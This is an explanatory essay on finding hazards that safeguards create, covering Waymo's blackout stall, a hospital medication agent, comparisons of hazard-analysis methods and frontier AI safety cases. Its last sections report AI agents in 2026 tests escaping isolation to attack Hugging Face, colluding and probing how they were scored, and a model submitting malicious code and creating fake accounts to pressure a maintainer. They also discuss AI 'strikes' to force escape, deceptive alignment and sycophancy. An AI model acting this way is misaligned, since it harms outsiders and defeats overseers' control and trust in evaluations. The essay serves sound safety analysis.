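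Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the regulator's definition, they couldn't proceed without outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo adds that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it probably mistook the number of stops for the number of cars.

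A small rise in demand can overload remote staff. Suppose they can answer ten requests a minute. Most cars wait only briefly if nine requests arrive each minute, but if twelve arrive, the queue grows by two a minute. After an hour, 120 cars are waiting and the next one will wait 12 minutes. An engineer who tested one car at one dark junction would see a short, harmless pause, because the hazard appears only when many cars need help at once. The stopped cars also got in one another's way. Stanford CIS notes that staff may have to free particular cars before others, which is difficult if the company treats each car as independent.

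*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's fire, police and emergency departments, describes the consequences. A stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Others obstructed crews on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. The agency identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It acknowledges that its records can't fully separate the harm done by the cars from that done by the power cut.

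Waymo had another safeguard, a hotline that emergency services can call to have a car moved. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and said that the surge in remote requests had also delayed answers on the hotline. This was a common-cause failure, because the power cut impaired both the cars' way of getting help and the city's way of having the cars moved.

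California has since tightened its rules, though the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) does not present them as a response to the power cut. Companies must prepare a structured safety case, answer emergency crews within 30 seconds, and direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order. The state's other regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, asked Waymo about the stoppages in January, but its proposed September ruling, *Track 1A Decision* (2026), deals with exemptions, permits, airports and purpose-built vehicles.

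Koopman's advice to wait still makes sense, but it depends on a remote worker responding. Waiting is the right fallback when a person may be trapped under the car and a remote worker can look within seconds, but not when hundreds of cars are queued for remote help and one of them is blocking an ambulance. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, calls for rules that guarantee backup remote staff in a catastrophic failure.

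### When people stop checking

A safeguard can also create a hazard by working well. People get used to it and check less, so they are less prepared when it fails than if they had never had it.

The earlier figure of 100 harmful events a year without the medication agent was based on staff checking as carefully as before. Suppose that after two years with the agent, staff check so much less carefully that removing it would lead to 200 harmful events a year. If the agent still prevents 85% of these, 30 still occur. Adding the eight from wrongful holds gives 38 a year, which is more than the original 23 with the agent but far fewer than the original 100 without it.

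During an outage, however, harmful events occur at a rate of 200 a year, or about 17 a month, compared with about eight a month at a hospital that never installed the agent. A month-long outage would harm about 14 extra patients, double the earlier estimate of about seven. Even so, the hospital would be better off without the agent only if outages totalled more than four and a half months a year. Reliance on the agent is therefore a reason to plan for outages, but rarely a reason to reject the system.

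An experiment on prescribing shows a similar pattern. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 senior medical students to prescribe for simulated patients, sometimes with software that warned of mistakes and sometimes without it. In the simplest cases, correct warnings reduced the share of mistakes that students missed by 38 percentage points, compared with no software. When the software failed to warn of a mistake, the share they missed was 33 points higher than with no software. About 66% of students also accepted a false warning.

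On these figures, the software would reduce missed mistakes overall if it caught more than about 47% of them. That calculation leaves out the false warnings, and experienced doctors might rely on the software less than students do.

In a more recent experiment, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from a language model chatbot. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice for three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for the others, although all 44 had taken a course on using AI. The trial shows that doctors accept bad advice, but it had no group without a chatbot, so it doesn't show that they would have done better alone.

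Staff may also lose skill, which matters even when they know the system is off. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI to point out growths in the bowel. Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without the AI. The study was observational, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could explain part of the fall.

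The hospital needs different remedies for these two problems. An alarm that sounds when the agent stops helps staff who have the skill but have become less watchful, but it does little for staff who have forgotten which drugs are dangerous together. The latter need practice. Switching the agent off for one day a month to provide it would harm about five patients a year, on the figures above. Practising on a copy of the record system would avoid that harm.

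### Analysing the safeguards

Analysts can look for all these hazards with the methods they already use, as long as they apply them to the safeguards too. For each safeguard, they can take five steps:

1. Write it down as a function, and ask what happens if it is lost or if it acts wrongly.
2. List the situations in which it might act, and check whether the state that it leads to is safe in each one.
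3. Ask what happens if many users need it at once, and whether it shares a cause of failure with another safeguard.
4. Ask what people will stop doing once they have it.
5. Change the design where necessary, then repeat the steps for whatever is new.

Suppose the medication agent loses its connection to the patients' records. The hospital has three obvious fallbacks.

| Fallback | An urgent antibiotic | A dangerous combination | 300 orders in an hour |
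|---|---|---|---|
| Hold every order | The patient may get it too late | The nurse can't give it | Pharmacists can't release the holds fast enough |
| Let every order through | The patient gets it on time | Only the staff's own checks protect the patient | Nobody waits, but staff who rely on the agent miss more mistakes |
| Ask a pharmacist about each order | The patient gets it on time if somebody answers quickly | The pharmacist can stop it | Requests pile up, as Waymo's did |

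None of the three is safe in every situation. The hospital might therefore let a short list of urgent drugs through, send the other orders to pharmacists, and call in more staff when 20 orders are waiting.

The short list is a new function, so the analysts repeat the steps for it. The list may be missing an antibiotic. It may also include a blood thinner used for clots in the lung, which would then reach a patient who is already bleeding. A nurse could catch that mistake if the screen clearly showed that the agent had not checked the order.

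Waymo's improvements need the same analysis. Waymo now has an alert for sudden rises in requests, and it can mark a region as blacked out so that its cars send fewer requests. If nobody marks the region, the queue may return. If the cars cross dark junctions more readily, they must still notice a police officer directing traffic by hand, as officers did during the power cut. California's two-minute order to leave an emergency zone needs an exception, because a car that obeyed it with somebody underneath would drag that person, as the Cruise car did.

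### Knowing when to stop

Each round of this process usually deals with less harm than the last, even though every safeguard calls for an analysis that may lead to another safeguard. Suppose the hospital gives pharmacists a pager that sounds whenever the agent holds an urgent drug. Each year, the pager prevents six of the eight harmful events that wrongful holds would cause, but its interruptions lead pharmacists to make mistakes that harm one other patient. A second pharmacist to cover the interruptions might prevent most of that harm and cause very little new harm. If the interruptions harmed seven patients a year instead of one, the pager would cause more harm than it prevents, and the hospital should remove it rather than add another safeguard.

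Engineers have several rules for deciding when to stop analysing and reducing risk. Under ISO 12100, machine designers should check whether each protective measure has created new hazards, and repeat the process until they have reduced the risk adequately. They should also try to remove a hazard from the design before adding a guard, which often leaves less to analyse. British law generally lets an operator stop adding safety measures when the cost of another would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Aviation engineers analyse minor failures in less depth than severe ones.

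All these rules depend on an estimate of the remaining risk. Saying "that would never happen" is not an adequate estimate, as the "insane hypothetical" at Cruise showed. If a scenario could kill someone, analysts should record why they consider it rare enough to accept.

They should also record the conditions under which they stopped the analysis. Waymo set up its confirmation checks for a much smaller fleet, and San Francisco's agencies now want companies to update their emergency plans whenever they add cars or expand their service areas. The hospital could record how many orders an hour its pharmacists can handle without the agent, and repeat the analysis before it connects another ward.

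## How many hazards the methods find

A hospital that has used all of these methods will have a long list of hazards but no direct way to tell what is missing. Researchers who test the methods have the same problem, because nobody has a complete list for comparison. But they can give the same process to two teams and compare the lists, or check a list against past incidents. In these tests, the lists differ a great deal.

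### Two teams, one process

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compares FMEAs that two teams from the same English hospital trust carried out in 2009. Both covered how staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The teams described the main steps in much the same way. Westgard (2012) summarises the comparison in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*. Each team listed about 50 failures, but only 17 were on both lists. They didn't agree on the five most important failures. One team recommended 26 changes and the other 39, with nine in common, so the choice of team would have affected what the hospitals did next.

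The overlap gives a rough idea of how much both teams missed. Ecologists use the same trick to count the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see how many of the next catch have marks. For hazards:

estimated total ≈ (length of first list × length of second list) ÷ number on both lists

For the antibiotics, this gives 50 × 50 ÷ 17, or about 147 failures. Each team found about a third of them, and together they found 83, or 56%.

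The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. The second assumption is clearly wrong. Obvious hazards tend to appear on both lists, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. If the judges compare the lists so strictly that they count two descriptions of one hazard as different hazards, the estimated total is too high.

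Shebl and colleagues also compared the lists with the trust's incident reports from the previous three years. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of types the teams had identified. Of the other nine, seven were missed doses, and in two the doctor had prescribed the wrong route for the drug. A missed dose is about the simplest kind of loss failure. Anyone who applied the guide word "no" to "give the antibiotic" would have found it, and the trust's database already contained examples.

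The teams had not anticipated 41% of the incidents, but with so few incidents, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 65%. Staff also don't report every incident. The reported incidents that matched the lists had caused little or no harm, so the comparison provides almost no evidence about rare disasters.

*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) describes a similar test at a London service that monitors patients on the blood thinner warfarin. One group of five used a health-care version of FMEA for six hours. Another group of five, with matching jobs, spent two hours on SWIFT, a brainstorm in which a facilitator asks what would happen if each step went wrong. The FMEA group found 72 risks and the SWIFT group found 61. If partial matches count as half, each group found about a third of the risks on the other's list.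 Potts and colleagues estimate that there are about 190 risks in all, and the two groups together found roughly 110 of them.

The groups also disagreed about serious risks. The FMEA group gave 12 of its risks the highest rating and marked them for further work. None of these had a full match on the SWIFT list, and seven had no match at all, including the risk that staff record the wrong dose.

The antibiotic teams used the same method and the warfarin groups used different ones, yet the overlap was about a third in both cases. This suggests that much of the difference between two lists comes from who does the analysis. The evidence is only suggestive, because the studies covered different processes and matching hazards requires judgement. Two of the warfarin researchers agreed only moderately when they first compared the lists independently.

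The two warfarin groups' lists also had the same gaps. Communication with family doctors and other services was largely absent from both, although earlier investigations had found it was a key problem. The groups had worked from the same diagram of the clinic's tasks, which covered only what the clinic controlled. Neither group mentioned needle safety, although the clinic takes blood samples. Two groups that start from the same incomplete diagram will tend to miss the same things, the equivalent of a common-cause failure among analysts, so the estimate of 190 can't account for hazards like these.

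### Does the choice of method matter?

Two studies by other researchers partly support Leveson and Thomas's claim that STPA outperforms older methods.

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) trained 21 students in fault trees, FMEA and STPA. The students worked in three groups of seven, and each group used every method once, on a different system each time: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. The researchers counted the software safety requirements each group wrote, not the hazards it found. The table gives the average counts.

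| Method | Share of all requirements reported | Share of requirement types covered | Minutes taken |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 |

STPA produced the longest lists. Groups using it wrote 36% more requirements than groups using FMEA but also took 23% longer, so much of the lead may come from the extra time. Fault trees were bound to do badly on this measure because each tree covers only one chosen event.

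The first column compares the lengths of the lists, so it doesn't show that STPA finds 44% of what there is to find. The researchers seem to have counted a requirement separately for each group that found it, because the figures add up to 100%. They would add up to more if each requirement had been counted only once. The comparison also rests on only three group results for each method.

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, looked at hazards directly. They analysed a car system that warns the driver of a collision and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. One researcher used STPA and found 22 hazards. Another used FMEA and found 21. Eleven of the STPA hazards matched 13 on the FMEA list, because two of them were broad enough to cover two entries each. That leaves 11 hazards that only STPA found and eight that only FMEA found. (A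 diagram in the paper puts the first of these numbers at nine, but the detailed comparison supports 11.)

Three of the 11 hazards missing from the FMEA list are false signals that make the car brake for no reason. The FMEA table consists mostly of warnings that don't sound and brakes that don't work, so the analysis again missed corrupt failures. FMEA can find such failures, since the paper's own explanation of the method uses a false activation of the brakes as an example. STPA missed an attacker who impersonates a measuring device. It also missed failures to switch between automatic and manual braking, which the FMEA analyst gave the highest severity rating.

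Sulaman and colleagues conclude that the two methods deliver similar results, although STPA described the causes in more detail. Each method had only one analyst, so the effect of the method can't be separated from the effect of the person using it. The FMEA analyst had 20 years of experience in industry, while the STPA analyst had at most five years in the field.

The three comparisons of hazard lists look like this side by side.

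| Study | What differed | Hazards on each list | Share of the other list that each found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shebl and colleagues | People | 50 and 50 | 34% |
| Potts and colleagues | People and method | 61 and 72 | 32% and 37% |
| Sulaman and colleagues | People and method | 21 and 22 | 50% and 62% |

The evidence that a second analysis finds hazards the first missed is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular method. A hospital that has done one FMEA would probably gain more by having different people analyse the agent than by asking the same people to recheck their table.

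### Brainstorming for "unimaginable" hazards

Adding analysts helps less if they all start from the same place. De Jong (2004) argues this about functional hazard assessment in air traffic control, in *Guidelines for the identification of hazards*. De Jong, who worked at the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, wrote the guidelines for EUROCONTROL, which wanted help finding hazards that its own method missed.

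Some hazards arise when a system works well. Air traffic controllers may rely too much on a good alerting system, or use it to move traffic faster. A function that helps in most circumstances may distract in others. Some hazards, such as a pilot's confusion about the aircraft's position, may be unrelated to the system's functions. Others are easy to describe as a failed function in hindsight but very hard to predict from a list of functions. The list may also omit a function that nobody recognises until it fails.

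De Jong calls these hazards "unimaginable", meaning that they are hard to imagine from that starting point, though they may be quite obvious to a pilot. In another example from the runway-crossing study that EUROCONTROL's manual describes, a pilot is waiting for the wake of the previous aircraft to clear. When the prescribed waiting time runs out, the pilot takes off out of habit, without permission. No equipment has failed, and an engineer with a list of the alerting system's functions would have little reason to think of this hazard.

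The remedy is to ask people who do the work to name anything that might reduce safety. De Jong's rules are quite specific:

- **Invite an active controller and an active pilot who did not help design the system.** People who did will find it hard to argue against their own work.
- **Keep the group to six at most, including a moderator and a note-taker.** While one person talks, the others stop thinking of hazards and try to remember the ones they already have.
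- **Ban criticism and analysis.** People who mention only the hazards they consider likely are doing a risk assessment in their heads, and not a reliable one.
- **Take a break every half-hour.** Ideas dry up because people get stuck on one type of hazard, not because they have run out of hazards.

A larger group can split into pairs, or its members can write hazards down and pass them to a neighbour who adds more. NLR has sometimes offered a bottle of wine for the most creative hazard and another for the last hazard.

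Afterwards, the moderator compares the results with hazards collected beforehand from databases and similar studies. If the group didn't find most of those, it probably missed others too. If it found only those, the moderator may have steered it too firmly. De Jong also expects at least half the hazards to involve people, and sees a much lower share as a sign that the group concentrated on equipment.

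The argument is convincing, but de Jong supports it with examples rather than a count of what each approach finds. The warfarin study shows one way that brainstorming can fall short. SWIFT is a form of brainstorming, but the facilitators led the group through the task diagram step by step, and the group largely missed what lay outside the diagram. The FMEA group raised the wider issue of patients' understanding of their treatment but set it aside because it didn't fit the process. Potts and colleagues recommend recording such issues and regularly reconsidering whether the analysis should cover them.

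At the hospital, a nurse and a pharmacist who had no part in designing the medication agent could spend a morning listing hazards. The nurse might mention that colleagues sometimes borrow a drug from another patient's supply when the agent has put an order on hold. The borrowed drug bypasses the agent's checks, even though every function of the agent is working. A long list from such a session doesn't mean the agent is unusually dangerous, since nobody has assessed the risks yet.

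### A language model as the second analyst

A second analysis takes a lot of staff time. Westgard reports that in published health-care studies, an FMEA took an average of eight people eight 90-minute meetings, or 96 hours in total. The hospital might therefore ask a language model for the second list. Engineers already build tools for this, including the one that *Who Analyses the Analyser?* examines. A model can apply every guide word to every message, which people find tedious, and it would probably have included missed doses.

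The length of the model's list would be a poor measure of its value. Suppose the hospital's analysts have found 60 hazards and the model produces 200 entries. When the analysts check them, 90 repeat other entries, 50 describe things that can't happen, 40 match hazards already on the analysts' list, and 20 are new. At ten minutes an entry, the check takes 33 hours. That is worthwhile for 20 real hazards, provided the analysts don't rush and discard real ones. Before they dismiss an entry about the agent cancelling an order as impossible, for example, somebody should confirm that the agent's account lacks permission to do it. The analysts should also look at the 20 of their own hazards that the model missed, because these may show what kind of hazard it tends to miss.

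Two lists from language models are a much weaker test of completeness than two lists from separate teams. If the hospital ran the same model twice, each run might produce 60 hazards, with 54 in common. The formula would then give a total of 67, which would suggest that the two lists had missed almost nothing. But the runs agree because they come from the same model, and they probably omit the same hazards too. Using another company's model for the second list may not solve this, because Kim and colleagues found that different models often make the same mistakes.

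People should write their list before they see the model's, for the same reason that brainstorming should come before functional analysis. The hospital could test the model by checking how many of the hospital's own unpublished incidents the model's list covers. Famous accidents would make a poor test, because the reports may be in the model's training data.

### What a safety case can claim

None of these studies would support the SCSC template's assumption that a single analysis produces a complete list of hazards, and Potts and colleagues warn against treating any one method as comprehensive. The hospital can claim more modestly that named people searched a stated part of its work using stated methods, and that it has estimated how much they missed. Several kinds of evidence can support this claim.

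One way to estimate how many hazards were missed is to have a second team repeat the analysis independently. Suppose one team finds 60 hazards, another finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. Multiplying 60 by 50 and dividing by 30 gives an estimated total of 100, of which the teams have found 80. The safety case should report that about 20 are probably still missing, and that the real number could well be higher. The second team should have different members and draw its own diagram of how the agent fits into the hospital, so that it doesn't repeat the first team's oversights.

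A second, independent analysis is feasible. Anjalee, Rutter and Samaranayake (2021), in *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety*, had two independent teams of pharmacists analyse how a Sri Lankan hospital dispenses drugs. But it takes time that hospitals often don't have. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, staff in children's hospital care proposed 19 topics over six months and completed eight analyses, while seven others failed for lack of time. Even using a second method is uncommon. Of the 62 studies in the *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, 49 used only one. The hospital could limit the second analysis to the parts of the agent's work that could kill someone.

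The hospital can also check the list against incidents that the analysts haven't seen, by counting how many are of listed types. If a share *p* of all incidents is of unlisted types, the probability that all *n* incidents in a sample are of listed types is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is roughly 3 ÷ *n*. So if all of 30 incidents are of listed types, the hospital can be fairly confident that no more than about 10% of its incidents are of unlisted types. The check can still miss rare, serious hazards, because a hazard that kills someone once in 20 years would probably not appear among the 30.

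Once the agent is in use, the hospital can log every new hazard, with the date and how somebody found it. If staff find eight new hazards in the first quarter, three in the second and one in the third, the list is probably getting closer to complete, as long as people are still looking and reporting. A model update or a new ward could make the number of new hazards rise again. In *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, Leveson argues that a log kept by safety engineers is not enough, because designers are unlikely to search it for entries that affect their part. The assumptions behind each analysis belong in the design documents, where engineers will see them before changing something.

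An incomplete list of hazards also affects the limits on harm. The hospital divided its whole allowance of 15 harmful events a year among three listed hazards, which left nothing for unlisted ones. If it used the 41% figure from the antibiotic study, it would reserve about six of the 15 for unlisted hazards and allow each listed hazard three instead of five. That figure is crude because it comes from 22 incidents at another trust and measures incidents rather than harm. A crude reserve is still safer than none, and the hospital could replace the figure with one from its own log after a year or so.

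## What safety cases for frontier AI cover

Frontier AI developers usually start from a much shorter list of hazards than the hospital's. Most of the safety cases that researchers have proposed for them begin with a few catastrophes, or with abilities that could lead to one, and argue that the model can't or won't cause those catastrophes. An ordinary failure, such as a wrong answer or an outage, matters in these arguments only if it could lead to a catastrophe on the list. Practice began to change in 2026, after AI agents acted against real targets during security tests.

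### Starting from catastrophes

*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out one of the first detailed methods. Developers describe everything they want to deploy, including the models, other software and the people who supervise them. They then list unacceptable outcomes, such as an AI system developing a weapon of mass destruction, or copying its *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model) off the company's servers. After justifying their assumptions about the setting, they divide the system into small subsystems, such as an agent and the program that monitors it. Finally, they ask how each subsystem could cause a listed outcome, alone or in combination with others.

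The paper models these steps on FMEA but reverses their order. Developers first choose the effects and then look for what could cause them, as in a fault tree, so the method can't reveal an outcome that nobody listed at the start. The list is also deliberately limited to catastrophes, which the paper illustrates with billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths.

The paper describes the sudden loss of an AI service as a threat that AI systems could make. If hospitals and power grids come to depend on AI systems, the systems could go on "strike" and refuse to work unless the developer helps them escape. The paper's examples don't include a faulty update that stops the same systems by accident, although patients would suffer just as much.

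Dependence also complicates the paper's example of how to respond to misbehaviour. In that example, developers who see a clear and competent attempt to cause a catastrophe withdraw all their AI systems until reviewers approve the safety case again. Suppose 300 hospitals use the medication agent and their staff rely on it. A month without it would harm about 14 extra patients at each hospital, or 4,200 in total. This fallback therefore creates a hazard, though it might still be the right choice.

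Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument: that the AI can't cause a catastrophe (inability), that safeguards would stop it (control), that it behaves as intended (trustworthiness), and that trustworthy AI advisers consider it safe (deference). They expect developers to rely on inability first. For this argument, a *red team*, a group that plays the attacker, lists ways to cause a catastrophe and turns them into test tasks. If the model can't do the tasks even after extra training on them, the developers conclude that it can't cause the catastrophe. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a red team won't think of every strategy, so developers also have to argue that the team is good enough at finding strategies compared with real attackers.

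### Starting from capabilities

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches an inability case, which argues that a system is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities. The case aims to show that the system has less than a one in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Developers set "red lines" for dangerous capabilities and test whether the model crosses them. Their evidence includes a report on how they identified the risks and who checked the result, so the sketch allows for a real search for hazards.

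Buhl and colleagues concentrate on capabilities because the companies' own frameworks do, but they write in a footnote that capabilities are far from the only risk factor and that a safety case may also need to cover system failure in high-risk settings. They also list malfunctions among the open questions for inability arguments, and give medical diagnosis as an example of a use that a developer might exclude from its case. A hospital that used the model for an excluded purpose would need its own safety case, which is why the BIG argument has separate layers for models and for the systems built on them.

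*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI Safety Institute, sets out an inability argument for cyberattacks. It starts with risk models, which describe how the harm could occur, and derives test tasks from them. The developers then decide how to run the tests and connect the results to the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The template identifies hazards from what the model might be able to do rather than from an analysis of how it might fail.

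In such a case, a low score is evidence of safety, but at the hospital it could indicate a hazard, because an agent that can't recognise a dangerous drug combination will let it through. An agent too weak to plan a cyberattack could also still do damage that takes no special skill, such as deleting the wrong database.

According to Feakins and colleagues, a 2025 paper by Hilton and colleagues pays more attention to risk assessment. It treats building a frontier safety case as a set of open problems, including how to decide which hazardous events the case should cover. That allows either a list of capabilities or an analysis of failures.

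### When a wrong goal counts as a hazard

Feakins and colleagues, safety researchers at York, object to how AI researchers have borrowed the safety case. Papers on frontier AI justify safety cases by their record in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. That record is relevant only if developers also adopt the methods behind it. Instead, the critics argue, developers tend to finish a model, test it, find nothing seriously wrong and conclude that it is safe to release. Aerospace engineers test engines against bird strikes, but an aircraft is safe mainly because of decisions they make throughout its design.

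The critics also find the treatment of hazards inconsistent. They take the example of a misspecified goal, where developers train or instruct a model to pursue something other than what they really want. They ask whether this becomes a hazardous event only when it could cause billions of dollars in damage, when someone could foresee a certain number of deaths, or when the model is superintelligent and deliberately scheming. They also ask who decides. (The question is in the longer version of the paper but not in the conference version.)

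The definitions in ISO/IEC Guide 51 mostly settle what counts as a hazard. Suppose the hospital's supplier trained its model on ratings from users, who preferred answers that agreed with them. A doctor orders a painkiller for a patient on a blood thinner and notes, wrongly, that she has already checked the combination. The agent defers to her and lets the order through. The badly chosen training signal is the fault, letting the order through is the failure, and the hazard is that the patient gets both drugs. The number of people who might die affects the hazard's severity, and whether the model was scheming affects the remedy, but neither determines whether there is a hazard.

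A threshold of billions of dollars is a rule for deciding which hazards to work on first. Developers may well need such a rule, but they can apply it after listing the smaller hazards, just as HAZOP teams record harmless deviations and the reasons for accepting them.

The critics' own example doesn't search for hazards either. Its argument assumes two hazardous events and adds "etc". In one, the model gives people material relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other is *deceptive alignment*, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing different ones. Assuming the hazards is reasonable in an example of how to lay out an argument, and the diagram has a place for confidence that the list is complete. But the example shows that even safety engineers find it natural to start with catastrophes that are already widely discussed.

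The paper also mentions a hazard that a safeguard creates. Developers might train a model on human ratings to make it less likely to give out weapons information, but this can also make it more likely to flatter and agree with users. Feakins and colleagues suggest that whoever is responsible for the risk may choose to accept this side effect. An analyst would first want to know where people will use the model, because flattery is a minor fault in a chatbot that discusses films but dangerous in the medication agent.

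### What companies put on their lists

Twelve AI companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The frameworks differ, but the evaluation organisation METR finds in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that they share several commitments, including halting development if "capabilities of concern" emerge before the company has suitable safeguards. Feakins and colleagues describe Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels as setting out capabilities that need safeguards. Both companies' frameworks also mention safety cases.

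Mylius found that frontier AI companies do not give details of any structured method for identifying hazards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) concludes more broadly that the field's new practices often fit poorly with established risk management and may even undermine it.

According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI prioritises a risk if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Three kinds of capability qualified: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI put others, including long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards, in a research category because they did not yet meet the criteria.

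These criteria are designed to exclude most ordinary failures. A wrongful hold on an antibiotic is plausible and measurable, and a resulting death cannot be remedied. But wrongful holds at one hospital are not severe by OpenAI's standard, and delayed treatment is not a new kind of harm. If an update caused wrongful holds at 300 hospitals on the same morning, the harm might be severe enough, but it would still not be new.

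Regulation has widened the list a little. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to show how its practices match new laws in California and the EU. The framework covers cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI names the same four risks and tells companies to look for others that could affect society as a whole. Loss of control depends on how a model behaves as well as on what it can do, so it is closer than the other three to a hazard created by the system's own failures.

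The International AI Safety Report, an expert review backed by many governments, includes both unreliable systems and loss of control in its category for malfunctions. The medication agent's mistakes and a model's escape from its developers therefore both count as malfunctions, although company frameworks mostly deal with escape. The 2026 edition warns, in a passage that NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free* quotes, that agents are riskier because people have less chance to step in before a failure causes harm.

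### The tests of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

The same month, the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported in October that no harm resulted. According to Anthropic, the model had internet access during the test and its cyber safeguards were off.

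Developers have good reason to turn safeguards off in a capability test, because an inability argument has to show what a model can do without restraint. Clymer and colleagues also want developers to train the model on the dangerous tasks first. A model in that state can do more damage than the version customers use, so testing, which is itself a safeguard, creates new hazards, as safeguards in cars and hospitals do.

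Earlier lists covered parts of this hazard. OpenAI already tracked cyber capabilities and was researching how models might undermine safeguards. However, its *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development only for models at its top threshold, "Critical". Models at the next level down, "High", needed safeguards only before release. OpenAI decided on 7 August, after the break-in, that its unreleased Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

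The governance framework from May mainly covers models that OpenAI has released. It covers internal models only where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. An agent that leaves its test environment arguably does that, so the framework may have covered part of the hazard too. Clymer and colleagues came closest to covering it. In a footnote, they count testing a model in a less secure environment than before as a form of internal deployment, so a developer following their method could have written a safety case for the test. They also tell developers to consider what many AI systems could do together.

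None of these documents has a separate entry for harm to outsiders during a test, though OpenAI and the institute may have had fuller lists internally. A functional hazard assessment of the test itself could have started with three rows.

| Function of the test setup | Failure | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Keep agents away from real systems | Agents reach them | An outside organisation suffers a real attack |
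| Keep agents apart | Agents exchange messages | Hundreds act together, and developers have less time to respond |
| Measure what the model can do | Agents learn how the scoring works | The scores mislead whoever relies on them in a safety case |

This was written in hindsight, but an analyst would still find the first two rows by applying the guide word "no" to each function, because they are plain loss failures. It is less certain that anyone would have rated them as likely. OpenAI said that earlier models had stopped when they met a restriction, while another experimental model, which could work for long periods, often kept trying. A test setup that was adequate for the earlier models had become inadequate because the model's behaviour had changed, although the setup had not.

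The third row matters to the safety case even if no outsider comes to harm. If agents adjust their behaviour to the scoring, the developer may underestimate or overestimate what they can do. A test that found no dangerous capability would then be only weak evidence that the agents lack it.

### How OpenAI's safety cases have changed

OpenAI has since added harm from its own research to its list. The company wrote in August that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. It paused some training for two weeks, isolated its research systems more strictly and extended its monitoring. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI is also rewriting its safety framework.

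Help Net Security reports that OpenAI aims for its new monitoring system to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For likely breaches of critical security boundaries, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In the worst case, an agent could therefore continue for an hour after detection. San Francisco's power cut suggests also testing how this safeguard performs when hundreds of agents set off alerts at once.

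In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The company describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because it doesn't yet know how to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not internal or external use of the models.

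Several of the guidelines deal with failed safeguards. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, says training should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. This avoids Waymo's problem of a fallback that depends on a busy person, and pausing a training run rarely hurts anyone. Developers should also be able to trace where they used a misaligned model's output, for example to train or grade another model. Otherwise, one model's fault could spread to others, which would then fail for the same reason.

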